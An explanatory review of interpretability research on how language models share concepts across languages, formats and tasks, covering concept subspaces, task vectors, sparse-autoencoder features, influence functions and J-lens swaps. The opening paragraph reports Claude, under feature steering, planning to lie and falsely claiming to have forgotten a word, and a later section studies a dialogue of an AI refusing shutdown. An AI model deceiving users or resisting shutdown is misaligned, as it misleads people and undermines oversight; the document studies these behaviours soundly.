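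Steering doesn't settle the question either. When the researchers set a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user. This shows that forcing the feature can produce deception, but not that Claude deceives without steering. The researchers think it more useful to ask when such features activate. In one test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, though its architecture makes this impossible. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

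### One inference in six forms

The examples from Claude show individual features that cross formats. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a set of directions shared by many kinds of reasoning. Their TriForm benchmark covers 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor, ordering objects by size, and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Each concept appears in English, Chinese and French prose, in Python, in mathematical notation and as a structured list of steps. The benchmark has three examples of each concept in each form, for a total of 324 short texts.

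The researchers ran these texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token in every layer. The distance between two vectors depended much more on whether the texts had the same form (correlations of 0.43 to 0.53) than on whether they had the same concept (0.10 to 0.20). The concept was still present as a small part of the vector, since a classifier trained to identify it in one form could identify it in another 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% by chance.

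To isolate that part, Yuan and Su averaged all the vectors for each concept, so that differences in form would largely cancel out. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 18 averages varied most, and kept the top ten. The models' full vectors have between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions. In the ten-dimensional subspace, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less.

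The intervention copies only this part of the vector from one run into another. The source and the target are the same concept in two different forms:

h′ = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target)

The rows of B are the ten directions, and multiplying a vector by BᵀB removes everything outside them. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for concept and one for form, with the target at (2, 5) and the source at (2.2, −3). Patching the concept coordinate gives (2.2, 5), whereas replacing the whole vector gives (2.2, −3). The researchers then measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

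| What the patch replaces | Top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| The ten shared concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions of greatest variance | 60–74% |
| The whole vector | 44–56% |

The first row is needed to interpret the second. Replacing ten random directions out of thousands hardly changes the output, so a score of 90% to 96% is not impressive in itself. The comparison with the directions of greatest variance is more informative. Replacing ten of those does much more damage, because they mostly encode form. In every model, however, the average for the shared directions lies above the paper's own 95% confidence interval, so the figures need some caution. The intervals run from 82% to 94% across the models.

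The method itself also produces some of the compatibility. It averages over form and then selects directions that separate the concepts, so two versions of one concept should have similar values along those directions, as with 2 and 2.2 in the example. Swapping similar values preserves the output whether or not the model uses those values to reason.

Removing the shared directions is a better test of whether the model uses them. This changed every model's predictions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.05 to 0.43. Removing five directions that encode form changed them by 0.70 to 2.02. The shared directions therefore affect the output, but less than the form directions. A more demanding test would be to substitute the values for a different concept and check whether the model draws a different conclusion.

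The study also does not show that reasoning needs only about ten dimensions. Eighteen averages can differ along at most 17 directions, so this method could not have found a larger subspace, no matter how many kinds of reasoning the models can do. However, some evidence suggests that the subspace is more than a list of the 18 concepts. When the researchers extracted it from half of the concepts, it still separated the other half well above chance.

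### From describing a plan to executing it

Patching the whole vector from English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the top predictions, but patching it from English into Python preserved only 16% to 22%. Yuan and Su attribute the gap to the difference between declarative forms, which state what is true, and procedural forms, which state what to do. They suggest that safety training in prose may therefore carry over poorly to code. The gap could also matter for plans, since a model might recognise a strategy in a description but lack it in the form needed to write a program that carries it out.

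The results don't fit this explanation very well. Copying from English prose into Chinese prose preserved only 27% to 50% of the predictions, even though both are declarative. The measure counts next tokens, and the likely continuations of a Chinese sentence or a Python function differ from those of an English sentence regardless of the reasoning. The texts also aren't fully equivalent. In the paper's example of modus ponens, the English and mathematical versions include both premises and the conclusion. The Python version defines a function that would return q if p were true, but it doesn't include the premise that p is true or a call to the function.

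The models only predicted what came next in texts that already contained their conclusions, so they didn't have to execute anything. The gap therefore shows that the state at the end of an English argument is a poor substitute for the state at the end of a program. Writing a program from a description involves no such substitution, because the description stays in the prompt and the attention layers can draw on it for every new token. Claude's unsafe-code feature is evidence that a representation can connect English and code, since it responds to discussions of security flaws and changes the code that Claude writes.

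A good description of a plan also doesn't show that the model can execute it. TriForm can't settle this, because its 324 texts are short and computer-generated, with three examples per concept, and none is a plan with several dependent steps. Testing whether a model can go from description to execution would require giving it a strategy in prose and checking whether the program it writes works.

### Learning a task in one medium and applying it in another

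In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested transfer between text and images more directly. They asked whether models that accept both can learn a task from one and apply it to the other through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, the prompt might pair the names of five countries with their capitals and then show a flag.

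The researchers took the middle-layer vector at the token just before an answer and called it a task vector because it summarises the task that the examples define. They then copied it into a run that contained only the picture. With this vector, Idefics2, the best of the three models they tested, answered correctly 51% of the time, averaged over six tasks. When the prompt instead contained the written examples followed by the picture, its accuracy was only 18%, and it often described the picture instead of performing the task. The model had formed a usable representation of the task but did not apply it to the picture without help, so it failed the second requirement for borrowing a strategy, that later computations use the encoding.

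Transfer also worked from images to text, though less well. Task vectors from image examples gave 42% accuracy on text questions, against 65% for vectors from text examples. Text examples were better even for questions about images, where vectors from image examples gave only 31%. Luo and colleagues suggest that images add a recognition step, since a model that doesn't recognise a flag can't learn from the capital next to it. When the task was to name an animal's young, vectors from images were right at most 4% of the time, whether the question was a picture or a word. Vectors from text were right 62% of the time on pictures.

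Some of these task representations exist before any training on images. Task vectors from Mistral, the text-only model on which Idefics2 was built, worked about as well on pictures (52%) as those from Idefics2 itself. Help with longer reasoning seems harder to transfer. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) computes how a worked solution changes a text-only model's internal state at the answer, then adds the average change to the model's image-capable successor. This raised scores on three visual benchmarks by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. A single vector may be able to represent a task such as "name the capital" but not a chain of reasoning.

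It is less clear how well models learn a task from pictures alone. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies in which apparent learning came from shortcuts, such as copying an answer from the examples or giving the most common one. To measure how much using images lowers performance, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *TwinICL*, which presents the same problems in words and in images. Each of its 38 tasks applies a hidden rule to a row of shapes, for instance "name the second shape" or "reverse the sequence". The shapes in the examples are either named or drawn, and the model answers in words both times.

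All six open models did worse with drawings of shapes than with the shapes' names. With 16 examples, the gap averaged 20 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, scored 95% on selecting a shape with names and 60% with drawings. On rearranging sequences, its score fell from 57% to 16%. The gap was small on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether two shapes matched, but many of those scores were near chance with both names and drawings. Telling the models the rule did not close the gap, so at least part of it comes from trouble applying a known rule to a picture.

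One reason may be that they process images and text with largely different components. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that three models use for matched tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers divided each circuit into the parts that process the data, the question and the answer, then swapped these parts between the image and text circuits. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on performance, so those parts did equivalent work with different components. Swapping the data parts reduced performance as much as using random components.

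The image representations came to resemble those of the equivalent text only in later layers, after the model had already used them to process the rest of the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the later image activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. They chose the layers that worked best, so this may be an overestimate. The same procedure usually helped less with text, which suggests that the benefit did not come merely from extra computation.

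In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether models could learn a rule from examples in text and in images. Models had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects, and only the examples showed whether to go by colour or by shape. With no examples, models scored between 39% and 50%, roughly what they would get by guessing between the two rules. Four examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88% in text but only to 64% in images.

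In the middle layers, the model's attention linked each example's label to the correct object, even when the final answer was wrong. The position that produces the answer hardly drew on the examples until later layers, when those links were less accurate. To show that the links matter, Wang and Li spread the model's attention evenly over the images, and accuracy fell to 45%. But this also prevents the model from focusing on the objects in the question, so it doesn't prove that losing the rule caused the drop. The attention patterns are more suggestive and agree with Luo and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a task without applying it.

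Xue and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a more capable model from OpenAI, a general instruction about the kind of task, let it reason before answering, and added captions that named the shapes. Together, these changes restored strong performance on five tasks where the gap had been large, although each alone had limited or inconsistent effects. The captions supplied information that the model would otherwise have had to read from the drawings. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can find and apply the rules when given a good description of the pictures, but not that it can reliably produce that description itself.

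## Whether abstraction grows with scale, and how reliable the measurements are

If larger models represent situations more abstractly, a large model may represent a problem as similar to ones in its training even when a small model does not. Much of the evidence that abstraction grows with scale comes from counting features, which researchers find by training a second network. A change in the count can therefore come from either the model or the second network.

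### Overlap between translations

To compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, Lindsey and colleagues measured the overlap between paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations in each layer. If A is the set of features active anywhere in one version and B the set for the other, the overlap is the intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English paragraph about a bridge activates five features (bridge, fog, tourism, full stop and English text), and its French translation activates four (bridge, fog, full stop and French text). They share three of the six distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5. A French paragraph about baking might activate features for bread, ovens, full stops and French text. It shares one of eight distinct features with the English paragraph, so the overlap is 0.125. This overlap between unrelated paragraphs is the baseline, and only the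 excess over it can come from shared content.

Comparison with unrelated paragraphs controls for features that are active in almost any text, but not for names and numerals that stay the same in translation. These could produce some overlap even in a network with random weights. Pairs that include Chinese are more informative than the English–French pair, because English and French share an alphabet and many spellings. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese.

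In its summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that the larger model shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. Such a ratio depends on whether the baseline is subtracted. If two models score 0.5 and 0.3 and the baseline is 0.1 for both, the ratio is about 1.7 before subtracting the baseline and 2 after. Comparing two models also can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences, such as training data.

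Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) returned to these results in *Circuits Updates* and found that the score also rises with the length of the text. Stray activations could accumulate in longer texts, or the model could build a fuller representation as the context grows. To test these explanations, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences, which are about as long on average. The last sentences usually overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Stray activations should have affected first and last sentences alike, so the result, which they present as preliminary, favours the fuller representation. Under either explanation, an overlap of 0.5 between paragraphs isn't comparable with 0.5 between sentences.

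Features shared across languages need not represent the subject of a text. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the features that several models shared most consistently across languages. Some marked the end of an answer and were active on the final punctuation in four to six languages. Others were active on the verb that introduces an answer. The strongest were concentrated near the step from reasoning to answer, not in the middle of the reasoning. These features are abstract because they don't depend on wording, but a model could have many of them and still represent the problem differently in each language.

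### The trend across five models

Yuan and Su's TriForm benchmark compares the models' vectors directly, without dictionaries. For each model, the table gives the peak correlations of vector distance with concept and with form, and how often a classifier trained on one form identified the concept in another.

| Model | Parameters | Concept correlation | Form correlation | Concept identified across forms |
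|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% |

Yuan and Su shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce, and all the real correlations were significantly higher. They conclude that the concept signal strengthens with scale. The concept correlation doubles from the lowest score to the highest, while the form correlation rises by less than a quarter. But even in Mistral-7B, the form correlation is 2.6 times the concept correlation.

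Size explains only part of the difference in scores. Mistral-7B scores above the larger Llama-3.1-8B on every measure in the table, which Yuan and Su attribute to training data. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was trained mostly on English web pages, but a third of the benchmark's texts are in Chinese or French. Its low score may be due as much to its training data as to its size.

The two Qwen models give the only comparison within one series. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, the concept correlation rose by 0.024, the form correlation fell by 0.016, and the classifier improved by seven percentage points. This is modest evidence that abstraction grows with scale, from one pair of models, both small by current standards.

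There is less support for the paper's further claim that different kinds of abstraction converge as models grow. The paper measured abstraction across languages, symbolic systems and text structures by the similarity between sets of vectors. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores widened from 0.030 in GPT-2 XL to 0.052 in Qwen2.5-7B, then narrowed to 0.018 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Training choices can also change how well a model generalises across languages without changing its size. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes models whose tokenizer and text formatting made the language of a text harder to detect. Among models trained with the same share of translated text, those for which detection was hardest consistently had the highest accuracy across languages. Expressing the facts in more ways also helped, but ten times as many events in the training data or ten times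 as much training did not. Developers usually change the training data when they make a larger model, so the larger model may share more across languages for reasons like these.

### Which training texts matter

Before researchers could compare features across large models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for abstraction in the training data. They asked how the probability of an answer would change if a model had one more copy of a given text in its training set. Retraining a large model for every text is out of the question, so they used an approximation from statistics:

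I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss on training text z, f for the log-probability of the answer, and H for the curvature of the average training loss. The text would push the weights in the direction −∇L. H⁻¹ shortens this step where the loss curves more steeply, and ∇f converts the step into a change in the answer's log-probability. With a single weight, a loss slope of −2, a curvature of 4 and an answer slope of 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. In a training set of N texts, an extra copy of the text would raise the log-probability by about 1.5/N.

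Grosse and colleagues applied this to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

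Mathematics and code followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's influential texts included a court case about the clips on an elevator, while the largest model's included a worked calculation of averages. For a search algorithm with meaningless variable names, the smallest model's influential texts included one that repeats the letters A, B and C, while the largest model's included the same algorithm in another programming language. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's most influential texts often contained the information needed to complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation.

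Grosse and colleagues also tested transfer between languages. They took the ten English texts with the most influence on each of two English prompts, then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated prompts. Their influence grew with model size. Two prompts are weak evidence for a general trend, but the increase is consistent with the later comparison of Claude models.

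The larger models were still sensitive to word order. A text that mentions the first President of the United States and then George Washington helps a model complete "The first President of the United States was". When the name comes first, the text has almost no influence on the completion. A model can therefore draw on texts with quite different wording but fail to use a fact stated in the opposite order.

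All these results depend on an approximation that considers small changes around the trained weights. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and analysed only the weights of the feed-forward layers.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues later applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same training data. They ranked five million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of the most influential documents demonstrated the procedure in formulae or code.

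Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never found the answers to mathematical questions there. The models seem to have learned a procedure that they can apply to new numbers, though the study covers only reuse within one type of problem. To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

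A stricter test requires knowing which texts a model learned from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. For the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained that pattern or fact.

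The share was as high as 86% for patterns such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where a plain keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%. Many of the remaining sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. A striking text at the top of a list is therefore weak evidence of where the model learned its answer. These models were all smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied, so the test can't show whether larger models draw on more abstract texts.

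Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten selections of data. Selections that were good for a 57-million-parameter model were generally good for the largest one too, even on tests where the small model did no better than chance. This might count against a change in kind between small and large models, but the researchers measured loss on test sets, which doesn't reveal why a text helped. A story about Hal could teach a small model some common phrases and a large one something about pleading. The largest model was also slightly smaller than the smallest one in Grosse and colleagues' comparison.

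### A larger dictionary on the same model

The number of features that researchers find can grow without any growth in the model. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Features in the dictionary | Unused in a sample of ten million tokens | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
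| About 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

All three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The number of features in use rose elevenfold, although the model was the same. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, and some features that look unused may just be very rare. A feature that becomes active once in ten million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of ten million tokens.

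A larger dictionary could even make a model look less abstract. Suppose the dictionary in the earlier example had separate features for the bridge in English and the bridge in French. The two paragraphs would then share two of seven features, and the overlap would fall from 0.5 to 0.29 although the model is unchanged.

Comparisons across models are hard to interpret. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-fold increase for a model with 16 times as many parameters. But the two models come from different developers, and the researchers also let more features be active at once in the larger model.

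A cleaner comparison keeps the dictionary size and model family fixed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted features that respond to a single word and its variants. With 16,384 features per layer, these made up 0.47% of the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger model may represent less of its input word by word, or it may represent so many other things that a dictionary of fixed size has less room for single words. They also found that single-word features make up a larger share of larger dictionaries, which fits the second explanation.

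### Whether the features are reliable

Training a dictionary again often gives different features, which shouldn't happen if the dictionary reveals the model's own units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. It also cites studies that qualify this result, finding that the features of different dictionaries span similar spaces and that the unstable features carry little information that helps predict the model's output.

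Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the activations equally well. In a plane, one might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Either pair can reconstruct any point, but no direction in one is close to a direction in the other. The penalty on active features is supposed to favour one pair, but may not do so strongly enough.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They paired each feature one-to-one with a feature from a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, and counted how many pairs were closely similar. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of pairs were closely similar after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore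 doesn't guarantee that another researcher would find the same features.

A feature can be easy to describe even if another dictionary wouldn't contain it. The usual automated test has a language model describe a feature from examples, then checks whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. Dictionaries trained on less data sometimes scored higher on this test than the reference dictionary, even though few of their features matched it.

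Reproducibility alone doesn't show that a feature affects the model's output. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features one at a time and measured how the model's score for the corresponding word changed. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, dictionary type and layer they tested.

Most of the effects were small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features tested, the average fall was 0.063, which lowers the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers and digits, it was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The result also depended on the dictionary. With LlamaScope, a widely used set, the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank 96% to 98% of the time, so the rest of the model's activations largely made up for the loss. Features from two other types of dictionary were harder to replace on the same model.

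Features for single words are the easiest to test, because anyone can check whether the word is present. Cho and colleagues think more complex features are probably at least as unstable, but they haven't shown it. A feature for betrayal or code errors might be less stable because its boundaries are vague, or more stable because it affects many words at once.

### Findings that do not depend on one dictionary

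Defenders of the method can reply that some findings hold up under interventions and with other tools. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features representing "small" or antonyms with other features, Claude gave the predicted answer in three languages, which an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons, which does not require training a dictionary. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the prompt's language, and tens encoded the word's meaning in any language. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the language neurons were most common in the final layers.

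According to *ADAG* (2026), separate studies also found very similar circuits in Claude and Llama for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuits first retrieve the state and then its capital. But people interpreted the circuit graphs by hand in both studies, so similar expectations may explain some of the agreement.

The link between abstraction and the middle layers has the broadest support. Overlap between translations peaks there in Claude, and the TriForm concept correlation peaks between a quarter and three-fifths of the way through the five models. When Grosse and colleagues restricted their calculation to the middle layers, the most influential texts were usually the most abstractly related to the prompt. In at least one exception, the Qwen models studied in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance*, the proportion of shared features rose all the way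 through the network.

Fewer independent studies have tested whether abstraction grows with scale. The comparison of Claude models, the Qwen pair in TriForm and the influence study all suggest that it does, and only the first uses a dictionary. Their agreement makes it likely that larger models, at least within one family, share more of their representations across languages and formats. The results don't give a reliable rate of growth, and a figure such as "more than twice" applies only to the two models compared and the dictionaries used to measure it.

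## How different computations reuse one internal concept

A shared representation helps with a new problem only if later computations can use it. If a model uses one representation of France to answer questions about its capital, its language and its continent, it needs to form that representation only once. A model might instead recognise France equally well in English, in Korean and in a photograph, yet keep a separate representation of it for each kind of question. Each would then need its own training, and none would help with a new kind of question. A model can also reuse an operation, such as addition, in tasks that don't look like arithmetic.

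### Addition without a plus sign

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path through the model's layers estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out the last digit. The second path includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Combining the two results gives 95, without carrying digits from right to left as children learn to do.

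Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts in which this feature was active. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* that broke off after the "19" of the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 should be 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation contains no explicit addition problem, but the feature for 6 and 9 was active and helped the model predict "95" as the next token. Another text was a table of astronomical measurements with the start and end time of each observation. The feature was active just before an end time, which the model could predict by adding the usual length of an observation to the start time.

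To test whether the feature affects the year, the researchers suppressed it in the citation and activated the feature for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the year should change from 1995 to 1998, and it did. The model therefore uses the same last-digit addition in sums and citations.

The experiment does not show how the model recognises that addition applies. The prompt "calc: 36+59=" supplies the operation and both numbers, but in the citation the model has to recall when the journal began and treat the volume number as a count of years from that date. Lindsey and colleagues leave this recognition step to future work. It corresponds to selection, the step at which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed.

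Other models reuse addition too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how GPT-J, an older open model, represents each number as a point on a helix and adds two numbers much like turning the hand of a clock. On a circle with the ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, interventions show that the same helix plays a part in subtraction.

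The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *a geometric calculator* that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition mechanism for months. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does not use a circle of twelve months, though that would be a natural method. The model has to convert months to numbers and back, but it needs no separate mechanism for adding months.

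### The Jacobian lens

Researchers found these cases by studying one operation at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a more general way to look for reusable concepts. They searched for representations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They then tested whether the model also uses these representations when it isn't about to say the word.

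Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens, which reads a vector from a middle layer as if every layer used the same directions for the same concepts. The Jacobian lens first translates the vector into the directions that the final layer uses. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it gives the change in each number of the final vector for a small change in each number of the middle one. These rates depend on the text, so the researchers average them:

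Jₗ = E[∂zᵤ / ∂hₜ], with u ≥ t

The vector hₜ is the residual stream in layer l at token position t, and zᵤ is the residual stream in the final layer at the same position or a later one. E stands for the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then reads a vector h from layer l as

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jₗh))

where W is the output matrix, as in the logit lens, and norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Each token also gets a direction of its own in layer l, its J-lens vector, which is the corresponding row of WJₗ.

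Averaging across texts separates a concept from its use in one text. Suppose pushing the activations in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of four texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 2. The average effect is 1 on "spider" and 0.5 on "8", so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the activation. These components account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. They carry meaningful content from about a third of the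 way through the layers until shortly before the output.

### France, China and 192 swaps

To test whether different computations use the same concept, the researchers exchanged one J-lens vector for another. Let the columns of V be the vectors for France and China, and let c = V⁺h give the amount of each in the activation h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap is

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

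where σ exchanges the two amounts and α is the strength, normally 1. In a simple case with three dimensions, the first might stand for France, the second for China and the third for everything else. The swap turns (4, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 4, 7). At double strength it overshoots and gives (−3, 7.5, 7).

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of France with that of China, using the same edit for every question. Claude then gave France's capital as Beijing, its language as Chinese, its continent as Asia and its currency as the yuan. The paper argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. That is slightly too strong, because one direction could overlap with several copies, but a shared representation is the simpler explanation for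 why the same edit changed all four answers.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question about each. Each category had four concepts, which gave 12 ordered pairs to swap and 192 trials in total. In 76 trials, the answer that suited the new concept became the most likely one. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, compared with 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps and none of the 48 number swaps. When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the original answer, but the new one often ranked higher than before.

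Number words were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, and across all the categories, weak concepts were harder to swap. The formula may explain this, because exchanging the amounts of two concepts changes almost nothing when an activation contains 0.6 of one and 0.5 of the other. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations for why small numbers are weak in the J-space. The model may compute with them outside it, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the number words.

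A longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gives some evidence for the first explanation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on Claude's answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, do enter it. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the most likely answer (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer (63 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which result it replaced, as expected if the next operation takes that result as input. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7), so Claude can represent operations as well as numbers in the J-space.

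The lens can also read some parts of the addition circuit. One addition feature takes in numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and promotes numbers that end in 95. A feature like this could join the two paths in 36 + 59. The lens can therefore detect some numbers, although it mostly misses the operands of a simple sum.

The idea behind these tests comes from neuroscience. According to one theory, the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once, so that they can work together on new tasks. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses. They think the use of one representation in many later computations closely matches what the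 theory predicts. They also suggest that any system that has to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results may develop this arrangement.

### Steps that never appear in the text

The prompt names the concept in the France questions, but in harder cases the model has to infer it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping that representation for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

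The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that depend on one unstated fact, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, apparently before the model had computed the answer. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for these successes, which is that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so swapping in "ant" could insert a 6 directly, with no further reasoning. If that were the cause, both swaps should work at the same depth.

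This check gave a different result on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the commentary that when his team tried to replicate the findings, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept for questions of this type. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by little more than a fixed "capital city" direction, so a model could reach the answer without a separate second step. His team reproduced the effect with words in other languages but not with arithmetic or poetry. He thinks those failures may reflect mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. The evidence for a separate intermediate step is therefore much stronger for Claude than for models in general.

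Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether the J-space has a special role, or whether any direction that encodes "spider" would work as well. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. To do this, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 questions.

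| What the swap exchanges | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

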